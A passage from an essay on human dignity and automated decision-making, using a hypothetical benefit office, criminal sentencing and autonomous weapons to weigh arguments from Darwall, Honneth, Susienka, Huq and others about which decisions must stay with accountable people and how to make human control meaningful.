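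Darwall's later view also changed his account of recognition respect. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) explains that he came to think his 1977 definition was too weak, because a person could satisfy it just by registering that someone else is a person, without having any dealings with her. A system at the benefit office could take proper account of the fact that a claimant is a person, for instance by never booking an assessment for a day she is likely to spend in bed. That might count as respect under the 1977 definition. On the later view, she must also be able to demand something of whoever is deciding, and the decider must be able to recognise the demand as hers to make.

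Waldron quotes a similar suggestion from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". Feinberg imagined a town called Nowheresville, whose people are very kind but have no rights. When someone treats them badly they may be hurt, but it does not occur to them that they have grounds to complain. Claimants would be in the same position if an automated office paid them all the correct amount as a favour rather than by right.

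A person can make a claim without having a job that involves important decisions, but somebody must be able to answer it, and externalising judgment may remove that person. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that a chatbot cannot take their place. On its account, respect between persons is reciprocal because each treats the other as someone who can make claims and answer them. Current chatbots imitate the language of such exchanges without having the moral and rational capacities they require. Developers seem to design chatbots to come across as human, and people respond by thanking and pleading with them.

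Van der Rijt and colleagues discuss complaints to a helpdesk chatbot. In the benefit office, a claimant whose payments have stopped might tell the chatbot that this is unfair and that she deserves an explanation. It produces an apology, but nobody has accepted that the office owes her anything. By their argument, she has offered the chatbot a kind of respect it cannot return, and has not shown enough respect for herself. They compare this to petitioning the horse that, according to Roman historians, the emperor Caligula planned to make a consul. A senator who had to do so would have been humiliated, even if the horse was gentle. Leibo and colleagues mention a modern appointment of a nonhuman official. In 2025 Albania's government said it had made an AI agent its minister for public procurement, as part of a campaign against corruption.

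The charge against the claimant seems harsh if the chatbot is her only way to complain. In that case, the office has put her in the senator's position and should take the blame. Still, the argument identifies a harm that a survey of claimants could miss.

The argument concerns current chatbots, so it does not establish that no machine could ever answer a claim. Chatbots have improved a good deal since the paper first appeared in February 2025. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes AI systems as now "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that nothing in the concept of a sense of justice, as Rawls uses it, rules out an artificial system having one. The paper takes this to be a general capacity to form judgments and restrain one's conduct in the light of moral norms. It credits present systems with considerable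 competence but does not say that they have the full capacity. If a machine could recognise that a claimant was entitled to make a demand, change its conduct because of it and stand by the change later, it would be doing what Darwall asks of the man standing on someone's foot. Refusing to count it as a partner would then look like prejudice.

Sceptics answer that good moral reasoning is not enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes them as requiring consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) accepts that people can judge a language model's output by moral standards, but denies that the model is a proper subject of moral responsibility, because it does not own the output as a commitment. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view from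 Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, arguing that a chatbot adapts to what the user types without reflecting on its own norms and changing course. Engineering may resolve part of this. A system that keeps no record of conceding a point has plainly not committed itself, but developers can give it a memory. If the missing requirement is consciousness, nobody knows how to settle the dispute.

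Leibo and colleagues would prefer not to wait. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical purposes, and they think communities can confer parts of it separately. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victim. Courts could do something similar to an AI agent that holds its own funds. This might get the claimant her money, but sanctions alone do not provide answerability, because she can be paid without anyone explaining to her why the damage happened.

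The benefit office can do a lot without resolving any of this. A claimant who types a complaint into a chatbot may be addressing the office through it, as she would by posting a letter, which does not damage her self-respect. If so, the most important thing is that a person who can restart her payments reads the complaint. Even a machine with every capacity the sceptics require would be a poor recipient for complaints if the office had given it no power to change the decision. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) also builds on Darwall but goes further, requiring that a moral agent own certain decisions.

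### Love, rights and esteem

The German philosopher Axel Honneth holds that people need recognition from others to have a stable relation to themselves. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he distinguished three forms of recognition, whose effects Schweiger describes in *The time of recognition* (2025). Love from family and friends gives a person self-confidence. Equal rights give her self-respect, because others recognise her as an autonomous subject. Esteem for her abilities and contributions gives her self-esteem, and in modern societies much of this esteem comes through paid work.

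People can be loved without making important decisions, as newborns are. Esteem depends on contributing something, but good judgment is only one way to contribute. An official whom a system outperforms may still be esteemed for her other contributions, if people notice and value them.

Rights are the difficult case. A person keeps her rights even if she never decides anything important, but Honneth thinks that when people obey laws they have a say in, they recognise one another as capable of judging which norms are right. If institutions stopped asking people for that judgment, they would still have their legal rights, but those rights would express less and less recognition of their capacity to judge. Honneth's account suggests a remedy. He explains the growth of rights to schooling and economic security partly by what people need to take part as equals. By the same reasoning, they could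 also have a right to whatever they need to keep exercising their judgment.

Schweiger separates misrecognition, in which others actively degrade someone, from non-recognition, in which they overlook her. Calling benefit claimants parasites is misrecognition. Externalised judgment seems more likely to produce non-recognition, since colleagues and neighbours stop asking the former officials what they think but have no need to insult them. Schweiger, who writes about poverty and insecure work rather than automation, also argues that recognition has to last to steady a person, and that the damage from being overlooked builds up over years. If that is right, occasional honours such as an annual dinner would do very little for the former officials.

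### Being held to a standard

*Is Automated Therapy Dignified?* (Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren, 2026) summarises the philosopher Suzy Killmister's account of dignity as a tapestry with three strands. Personal dignity comes from meeting standards a person sets for herself. Status dignity comes from belonging to a group, such as patients or queens, whose members others must treat in certain ways. Social dignity comes from living up to the standards of a community. Killmister's sense of "social dignity" is narrower than the general one, which also covers much of the status strand.

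Others can violate a person's social dignity by making her do something the community considers degrading, or by exposing her when she has done it, for example by circulating photographs of her drunk and behaving badly. She can also lack social dignity if no community holds her to its standards. An official whose decisions no longer take effect faces this risk. If she skims a file, the system's decision goes ahead anyway, and her manager has no reason to reproach her. Adults excuse small children from many standards, but tend to resent being excused in the same way themselves.

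Communities hold people to standards in everyday matters as well as in important decisions. They expect people to keep promises, turn up to choir practice and visit their fathers. Social dignity could therefore survive even if people no longer made the important decisions, wherever they still expected things of one another and minded when those expectations weren't met. It would be most at risk among people whose only demanding role had been the job they lost.

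Killmister's account describes which standards people enforce, and some of those standards are unjust. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren point out that in many societies a person loses social dignity when others learn that she is mentally ill, which is usually wrong of them. They also think a machine may sometimes protect her dignity better than a person would, because some people find it less demeaning to tell a machine about their problems. A claimant might likewise find it less demeaning to tell a machine whether she can wash herself. But she would need to trust the office with her answers, and the record of commercial software is not encouraging. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study which found that 44% of 578 mental-health apps shared personal health information with third parties.

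Tamez and Symons apply this approach to judges, whose professional community has standards for how they dress and how they treat staff, lawyers and clients. A judge gains the dignity of her office when she is appointed, but she has to maintain it through her conduct and may lose it when she retires. Giving reasons is the most important part of that conduct, so Tamez and Symons worry about an opaque system that does the interpreting for her.

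Tamez and Symons use the American federal sentencing guidelines to warn about anchoring, in which a suggested figure pulls a judge's decision towards it. From the 1980s the guidelines obliged judges to follow a structured framework for choosing sentences. The Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, but judges still rely on them heavily. The example can also be read as mild reassurance. Federal judges had far less discretion over sentences for nearly twenty years, yet they went on finding facts, explaining outcomes in open court and receiving the deference due to a judge. Explaining a decision may do more for a judge's dignity than having discretion over it. The evidence is thin, since Tamez and Symons give no measurements of judges' standing before or after the change.

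They also describe "collegial pushback", in which a judge with a difficult case consults a colleague, who argues with her until she properly reconsiders. They doubt that a machine can do this, because she has to feel pressure from a human being whom she trusts and regards as at least her equal in knowledge. A system that decides more accurately than she does may well have the knowledge, but it is less clear that she would feel ashamed to disappoint it, and a standard has more force when a judge cares what her critics think of her. An office could create this pressure by having officials read and criticise one another's reasons.

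### What people confer, they can withdraw

On all these accounts, standing depends on people treating one another in certain ways, so it can be lost if they stop. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe someone who lets an AI assistant handle her diary, then draft her emails, and eventually suggest her goals, until she only approves its plans. If many people lived this way, society might come to value personhood less. Leibo and colleagues also warn that giving personhood to machines could dilute human status, as a title loses value when a government grants it too freely.

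States have withdrawn standing before. In 1935 Germany's Reich Citizenship Law took citizenship from Jews by ordinary legislation. Arendt, who spent years as a stateless refugee, wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that stateless people had lost something more basic than any particular right, a place in the world where their opinions mattered and their actions had effects. Rights that supposedly belonged to every human being did not protect them just when they had no other status to rely on. Her description could partly fit citizens whose judgment no institution needs, though they would still have a state and its courts.

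In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as its main test for discrimination, and Waldron cites the change to show how easily courts alter direction. But one of the court's stated reasons was that the test had become "an additional burden on equality claimants". Claimants kept their right to equality and no longer had to show an injury to their dignity as well. Waldron's worry about the detention of terrorism suspects is more serious, because officials dismissed protections that previous generations had extended to every prisoner, calling them "quaint and obsolete".

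People can use law to entrench the standing they confer on one another. Article 1 of Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and another article prevents any majority, however large, from removing that principle by amendment. Waldron describes a case in which the Constitutional Court applied Article 1 to a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the passengers had the same dignity as anyone else, even if they had only minutes to live, and that the state could not kill them to save others. For the same reason, a parliament that came to see most citizens as useless could not lawfully lower their rank on the ground that they no longer contributed anything.

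Entrenchment still relies on judges to strike down laws and on officials to obey the judges. Waldron looks for a connection between law and dignity that is harder to break, and thinks he finds it in the everyday practice of leaving people to understand and follow rules. A government that governs this way has to treat its subjects as able to do both. Machines weaken that protection, because a government that can use them to set the speed of every car and adjust every payment directly has less need for anyone to understand the rules. It would have to preserve the practice deliberately.

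The accounts of inner worth help to explain why it should. If standing were only what a community confers, people whose community stripped them of it would also lose their grounds for complaint. Leibo and colleagues answer this without making claims about human nature. They say people have learned from painful experience that describing a group as mere means makes cruelty to it easy to justify, and that this is reason enough to keep the norm of dignity. It is a good reason for anyone who remembers the experience or cares about the group. Someone who does neither would need a different reason, which is that the group had a claim on her all along.

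The table compares these accounts with those that rest on capacity, religion or vulnerability.

| Account | What standing rests on | Whether it survives externalised judgment | What institutions must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | The capacity for morality | Yes if potential is enough; less clearly if the ability must be developed | Occasions to use moral judgment |
| Rawls and Carter | A minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of one's good | Yes, for everyone who stays above the minimum | Equal basic rights that ignore differences above the minimum |
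| Catholic teaching | Creation in the image of God | Yes | A part for everyone in common work |
| Nussbaum | The needs and capabilities of a human animal | Dignity survives, but people may lose the chance to use their practical reason | Real opportunities to exercise each capability |
| Kittay | Every person's relation to someone who cared for her | Yes | Support for carers and the people they look after |
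| Disability convention | Equal legal capacity, whatever a person's mental capacity | Yes for her own affairs; it gives her no say in an office's decision | Help with making decisions, in place of a substitute decision-maker |
| Waldron | A high legal rank that everyone holds | Partly: security and hearings can survive, but people apply fewer rules for themselves | Entrenched rights, hearings, and rules that people interpret |
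| Darwall | Equal authority to make claims on those who can answer | Yes, if someone can still answer | A person who receives complaints and can change the decision |
| Honneth | Love, rights and esteem | Love survives; rights survive but may become hollow; esteem for good decisions fades | Lasting rights to take part, and other ways to earn esteem |
| Killmister | Personal standards, a community's standards, and membership of a group | Yes, where people still expect things of one another | Roles with real expectations, and protection from humiliation |
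| Tamez and Symons, on judges | An office that its holder keeps up by giving reasons | Only if judges still work out and explain the reasons | Time to write reasons, systems that explain their outputs, and criticism from colleagues |

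## Choosing which decisions a person must still make

Several of these accounts give an institution a reason to keep people making decisions, but they do not settle which decisions. A benefit office, for example, books appointments, pays claims, refuses them, accuses some claimants of fraud and works out what "reliably" means. A right to a human decision is a right to have a person make certain decisions about you, even if a machine would make them equally well. If the machine would decide better, as in the benefit office, honouring the right means accepting more mistakes. A designer therefore needs to know what a person adds to a decision besides accuracy, and when that is worth the extra mistakes.

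### A correct decision that nobody stands behind

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that an institution can wrong someone by letting a machine decide about them, even when the machine decides correctly. She begins with roles that give one person duties to another, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. A judge whose decision will change a defendant's life owes him recognition respect as well as the right answer. For Susienka, this means the judge must bear the decision's moral weight by endorsing it for this particular man, aware of what it will mean for him. A system can recommend eight years in prison but cannot take responsibility for imposing them, and a judge who merely reads out the recommendation has not taken responsibility either. The court therefore fails to respect the defendant, even if every expert would have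 chosen the same sentence.

Writers on AI often discuss "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Susienka's complaint applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the system correctly refuses a claimant who will now have to give up her car. The office has made no mistake, but nobody there has considered what the refusal will do to her and decided that it is still right.

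Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions diminish themselves. A judge who applies a harsh law to one defendant after another must keep asking whether the law should be so harsh. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka argues that democracy depends on citizens who feel "effective responsibility" for their society, and that they could lose this feeling if machines worked out their preferences and acted on them. This is a reason for people to keep making some important decisions, but it doesn't determine which ones.

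The argument assumes that AI cannot take responsibility. Susienka says this is because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and our bodily vulnerability. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason that avoids the dispute about consciousness. A system may predict the consequences of its actions very well without bearing any of them. Engineers can alter or restrict it, but it has no job or licence to lose. This premise is firmer, but it shows only that somebody must answer for the system, not that a person must decide each claim. The head of the benefit office could lose her job over the system's refusals without having read a single file.

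Susienka adds that even a machine able to bear the weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. But a judge is usually a stranger to the defendant, and her duties to him begin when the state appoints her and gives her the case. If a state could appoint a machine the same way, the only missing relationship would be that of fellow human beings or fellow citizens.

She also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That claim is too strong. A patient learns something important when a surgeon says that one in ten patients dies during the operation, and officials also draw on their experience of earlier claimants. A claimant can fairly demand that the decision-maker consider everything relevant about her, including the day in bed. A system may do that more thoroughly than an official with forty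 files to clear.

That official also poses another problem for Susienka, because by the thirtieth refusal of the week the official may feel nothing. Susienka says that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold", so her argument seems to condemn much of the existing bureaucracy as well as the machine. Susienka could accept that, or she could reply that bearing the weight of a decision depends on what the official undertakes rather than what the official feels. A calm surgeon still takes responsibility for an operation. Similarly, a tired official takes responsibility for a refusal if she has read the file and is prepared to defend the result, but not if she has only signed the refusal.

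The number of files matters on either view. If the office left 7,000 of its 10,000 claims to the system and kept all its staff, each person's load would fall from forty files a week to twelve. Reserving fewer decisions for people could therefore produce more of what Susienka wants.

### Fellow citizens and contested values

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, explains why fellow citizenship might matter by comparing a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and has little reason to mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But even if a robot judge's sentence is less biased, the defendant loses what Tasioulas calls reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law. Presumably, the idea is that a human judge lives under the law she applies and could be tried under it herself.

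A decision should be reserved for a person when it is something a community does to one of its members, such as imposing a criminal sentence. High stakes alone are not enough. A missed cancer can kill, but a diagnosis is a finding of fact about the patient, so it need not be reserved. Refusing a disability benefit involves both a finding of fact and an act by the community. The office establishes how far the claimant can walk, then declines to support her on behalf of her fellow citizens.

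Tasioulas also argues that some decisions have no single best answer. A court deciding bail may consider the gravity of the charge and what detention would do to the accused's children, as well as the risk that the accused will abscond or reoffend, which some researchers treat as the whole question. There may be no uniquely correct way to balance these factors, in which case two judges can disagree without either being mistaken. Tasioulas sees this as a reason to leave such choices to people, who express and develop their characters by choosing among reasonable options.

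That works well for a woman choosing between teaching and surgery, but less well for an official deciding a claim, because the claimant has no interest in helping the official express her character. Two people with the same condition might get different answers depending on which official handled their claims. Tasioulas acknowledges the demand to treat like cases alike, but doubts there is one right way to balance it against the value of human choice.

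Contested values do, however, weaken the claim that the machine is more accurate. The system's 8% error rate measures how often it disagrees with an expert panel. Suppose the panel splits three to two on whether a day in bed means that a claimant cannot walk "reliably", because its members disagree about what the benefit is for. Then neither answer is clearly an error, and the system's record gives it no special authority. Someone answerable to the public should choose and publish the answer. A machine can then apply it to the next thousand claims, which also ensures that like cases are treated alike. Contested values are therefore a better reason to have people make the rules and decide the cases that no rule fits than to have them make every decision.

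### Whether a claimant can waive the right

Smith's distinction between deciding for oneself and deciding for others also helps sort decisions. When a claimant decides about her own affairs, the law need only leave her free to refuse a machine's help. Her claim to an answerable office applies when an official decides about her. According to Legal Theory Blog, Smith thinks this claim resolves the apparent conflict between accuracy and a judge's independence, because the judge can use the better analysis as long as she adopts it as her own.

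People can usually waive claims that belong to them, as a creditor can forgive a debt. A claimant might therefore accept a more accurate decision in place of one that someone must answer for. Susienka would also let people choose an AI judge, for instance because the courts in their country have treated people like them unfairly.

The choice between the system and an official has to be a real one, though. If the system answers in a day and an official takes five months, a claimant with rent to pay will choose the system even if she wants a person to answer for the decision. Other citizens also have an interest in knowing who exercises power in their name, and she cannot waive that interest for them. The office can avoid most of the difficulty by letting the system pay claims at once and sending every proposed refusal to an official, so that nobody has to choose in advance.

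### The non-delegable core

*The Non-Delegable Core* (Engin and Hand, 2025) is named for the functions of government that must stay under human authority, however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. Engin and Hand also describe a paradox in which a system's success makes it harder to oversee, because the better it performs, the less able anyone is to second-guess it and the greater the pressure to defer to it.

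*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person must take part in making certain core decisions, not just review the output afterwards. These include decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgment that nobody could fully specify in advance. Unlike Weizenbaum's argument, this one depends on who can answer for the decision rather than on the machine's shortcomings, so better machines do not affect it.

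They consider three objections. The first is that people wrote the system's rules, so its decisions are already human. They reply that the core consists of cases the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. The second is that a different AI system could do the checking, but they say this adds another check and still leaves no person with the final one. The third, which they take most seriously, is that a good system is more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They agree, but say this improves the output without making anyone answerable for it.

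Someone can answer for a decision without making it. Engin and colleagues describe an older form of government in which a minister took responsibility for every decision made under her authority. Her officials made those decisions in her absence. She could answer for an official she had never met, so perhaps she could also answer for a system she had approved.

Australia's government progressively removed human review from automated debt notices under its Robodebt scheme, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. It took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. This is good evidence against leaving everything to a distant minister, but an office could also appoint a named official to answer for each batch of automated decisions.

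The core could also be very large, since a decision needs to meet only one of the criteria. Engin and colleagues count a welfare determination as an example, so the core could include all 10,000 claims. They leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

They add that some harms appear only in aggregate. If the system refuses slightly too many people whose conditions fluctuate, each refusal might look defensible to the official who reads it, and only someone comparing thousands of refusals would notice the problem. Engin and colleagues therefore want people to monitor the whole pattern continuously, with the power to correct it, which brings them close to their main opponent's position.

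### The case for a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the main justifications for such a right and concludes that none supports it in general. Susienka mistakenly lists Huq among its advocates. People choose a system's goals and training data, so in a sense every machine decision already involves people. Huq argues that the right adds something only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has classified someone.

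Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to strongly support human review, but Huq points out that a reviewer would also hear from people whom the system had rightly refused, and would believe some of them. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to their children's deserved low grades and get them raised.

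Some evidence suggests that human corrections can make decisions worse. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. Huq also cites research by Crystal Yang, which found that differences between judges doubled after the federal sentencing guidelines became advisory. A defendant could get six months more just because the case went to a harsh judge.

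Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess her flaws in a few minutes, and the stranger may dislike her. She might hope for his mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so it is a poor basis for a right. The demand for individual treatment is not a clear reason to prefer a human decision either, since machines can consider individual evidence and people often generalise.

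Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The system would have to use sound data and meet legal standards of fair procedure, privacy and equality. Regulators and courts would examine its performance as a whole, because correcting errors one at a time can delay fixing their cause. On this view, Taylor's complaint should be that a badly made system judged her. A mistake in her case is not enough, since even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people.

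A related argument is that respect for claimants can count against a right to a human decision. Suppose the office has officials decide every claim to protect claimants' dignity. An official wrongly refuses a woman whom the system would have paid, and she learns that the office knew its officials made 50% more errors than the system. It would be little comfort to her that a human being had taken responsibility for the decision. Taking her seriously as a person includes taking reasonable care to get her claim right. Engin and colleagues accept a version of this argument, saying that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes.

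The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* builds on Huq and suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually demand decisions by AI. That change would undermine any case for a right to a human decision that depended on how people feel about machines, but not a case that depended on answerability.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), by contrast, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and may never be able to. They also warn that automation can change what an institution is deciding, because automated systems tend to favour whatever is easy to quantify. An office might start by asking whether a claimant can walk "reliably" and end up counting days. But they concede that people often review algorithmic output badly, so adding a human reviewer is not an easy fix.

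Huq shares part of their concern. He would keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment because he thought machines could not make them competently in the foreseeable future. That was reasonable in 2020, but if the Cosmos Institute is right about how well AI systems now reason about morality, his argument no longer excludes them from many decisions. Anyone who follows Huq would have to accept machine sentencing once machines were good enough at it, or reject it for a reason like Tasioulas's. Huq's objections are more persuasive about routine claims, where an answer is usually right or wrong and errors are easy to count.

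### What it costs to reserve refusals

If officials decide all 10,000 claims, they make 400 more mistakes a year than the system would. Suppose instead that the system pays the 7,000 claims it approves, and officials decide afresh the 3,000 it would refuse. If the error rates stay at 8% for the system and 12% for officials, the system makes 560 mistakes and the officials make 360. The total is 920, which is 120 more than if the system decided every claim.

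The kind of mistake changes too, because officials who see only proposed refusals cannot refuse anyone the system would have paid. On its own, the system would wrongly refuse 240 of the 3,000. If its errors overlap with the officials' in the same proportions as before, officials would pay 120 of those 240 and refuse the other 120. They would also pay 240 people who do not qualify.

The office therefore makes 120 fewer wrongful refusals and 240 more wrongful payments. Judged by outcomes alone, this is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment. It often will be, since a refusal can leave someone unable to get out of the house. Huq would reply that money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need, which is a serious point if the budget is fixed. But a person also answers for every refusal, which is a benefit the error count leaves out.

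These figures depend heavily on the assumption of equal error rates. Proposed refusals may be harder than the average claim. If officials got 20% of them wrong and the system 10%, reserving refusals for officials would add 300 mistakes. But officials with twelve files a week should do better than officials with forty. If their error rate on these claims fell to 8%, reserving refusals would add no mistakes, and the only cost would be salaries.

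### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When the targets are people, the decision to attack is grave and irreversible, so this looks like the clearest case for requiring a human to make it. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a person must make a considered decision before anyone takes a life, and may not delegate that decision to an automated process. Otherwise, he argued, the killing is arbitrary, however well the machine chooses. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. He later argued that such weapons treat their targets as objects, because nobody has considered whether the person should die and the person has no one to ask for mercy.

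Critics doubt that ordinary weapons are any better for human dignity than autonomous ones. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher pointed out in 2016 that it makes little difference to the victims of an air raid whether the bomber has a pilot. A crew flying several kilometres up does not consider the individuals below. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against resting the case on dignity alone, because people understand the word in too many ways. She thought it clearer to object that the weapons might fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

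This is the problem of the overworked official again, with far worse consequences. A defender of the dignity argument can say that somebody chose the bomber's target and can answer for it. But a commander might also be able to answer for an autonomous weapon if she sent it to a small area for ten minutes and knew what it would attack there, though not if it roamed a city for a month. The argument therefore supports limiting where and how long a weapon operates and banning weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot.

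Susienka leaves weapons out of her argument, partly because soldiers often have no time to take back control and partly because the argument depends on duties of care. Doctors have such duties to their patients, but soldiers don't have them to the enemies they are fighting, even though the laws of war limit what soldiers may do. The stakes are higher with weapons than in sentencing, but one of the best reasons for reserving a decision for a person doesn't apply.

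Accuracy could also be a reason to let the machine decide. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. If he is right, insisting on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths. But Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, suggests there might be an obligation to keep a person involved if doing so reduced the use of lethal force without seriously harming the war effort. For example, suppose human crews hit the wrong target in 12% of strikes and autonomous weapons in 8%. If the autonomous weapons make strikes so cheap that commanders order 200 instead of 100, the number of wrong targets hit rises from 12 to 16.

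Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged them to act before the weapons spread, as they did when they banned blinding lasers. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the efforts as having "run aground". That seems slightly too gloomy, since governments now have a deadline for a text, but they have not yet reserved any decision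 for a human being.

### What courts and legislators have reserved for judges

Legislators began reserving court decisions for people long before machines could write a plausible judgment. A French law of 1978 barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as the basis for a decision that assesses human behaviour. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, is broader. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include automated decisions authorised by a national law with suitable safeguards. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

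In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Huq discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on how much a judge may rely on a computer-generated risk score when sentencing. It held that such a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. The judge in the case had seen a score, but the court upheld the sentence because he had other reasons for it.

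Colombia's Constitutional Court took a similar approach in 2024, when it reviewed the case of a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had already reached his decision, but it warned that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning. Both courts let judges read what a machine had written but required them to do the reasoning behind the decision themselves.

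The High Court of Kerala, in India, set a stricter rule in its 2025 policy for the state's district courts. Judges and their staff may use approved AI tools for limited purposes, and a qualified person must check machine translations, but they may not use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. The ban on findings matters because a finding of fact can settle a case before anyone considers the law. The policy is simpler to apply than *Loomis* because nobody has to work out how much a score influenced a judge. Its disadvantage is that it excludes AI even where AI would catch a judge's mistake.

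None of these rules depends on showing that judges are more accurate. They fit Smith's view that a litigant has a claim to a judge who makes the analysis her own. A separate problem is that a judge or official who has seen the machine's answer may not really decide for herself, in which case reserving the decision for her achieves little.

### Sorting the office's decisions

The arguments suggest four criteria for reserving a decision:

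- **Stakes.** A decision that could change someone's life calls for a person who takes responsibility for it. But high stakes also make errors worse, so they favour the machine when accuracy is most of what the person wants, as in a diagnosis.
- **Reversibility.** If the office can fully undo a mistake, a machine can decide first and a person can step in later. Back payments do not restore a home that the claimant lost while she waited.
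- **Existing duties.** A judge, doctor or benefit office already owes something to the person concerned. A company choosing which advertisement to show her owes her much less.
- **Contested values.** Where reasonable people disagree about the purpose of a rule, the machine cannot claim to be more accurate, and someone answerable to the public should choose.

The office has duties to every claimant, so in its case the other three criteria do most of the sorting.

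| Decision | Stakes for the claimant | Can the office undo it? | Are values contested? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an assessment | Low | Yes | Rarely | The system |
| Paying a claim | High, but in her favour | Mostly, though reclaiming money causes hardship | Rarely | The system, with officials checking a sample |
| Refusing a claim | High | Only in part | Sometimes | An official |
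| Accusing a claimant of fraud | Very high | Hardly, once others know | Sometimes | An official |
| Settling what "reliably" means | High, for thousands of people | Yes, but slowly | Yes | A senior official or tribunal answerable to the public |

As the system improves, reserving these decisions for officials will lead to more wrongful payments for each person helped. Suppose the system's error rate falls to 2%, so that it wrongly refuses only 60 people in 3,000, while the officials' rate stays at 12%. Even if officials found all 60, they would make 360 wrongful payments, or six for each person they helped. Some offices might then reserve only refusals that leave a person without enough to live on, or those that depend on a disputed reading of the rules. Susienka would leave such choices to public deliberation, so each year the office should publish the number of wrongful payments per person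 helped, along with its list of reserved decisions.

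## Making sure the responsible person really decides

A benefit office could require an official to make every refusal and still change almost nothing. She opens a file, sees that the system recommends refusal, skims a summary and clicks to agree, and the letter goes out in her name. Whether she has decided anything depends on what she understands, how much time she has, whether she saw the recommendation before the evidence, and how hard it is for her to disagree.

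### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where diplomats had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They point out that having a person "in the loop" is not enough if all she does is press a button when a light comes on. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that someone controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process.

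Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A record of correct decisions does not establish that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a benefit system could get 92% of claims right mostly by checking for a letter from a hospital specialist, because people who cannot walk far usually have one. It would then refuse a woman who cannot walk far but has only seen her family doctor.

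Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer for it but think the weapon is better than it is. Because no single person understands both things, nobody is in control of the weapon.

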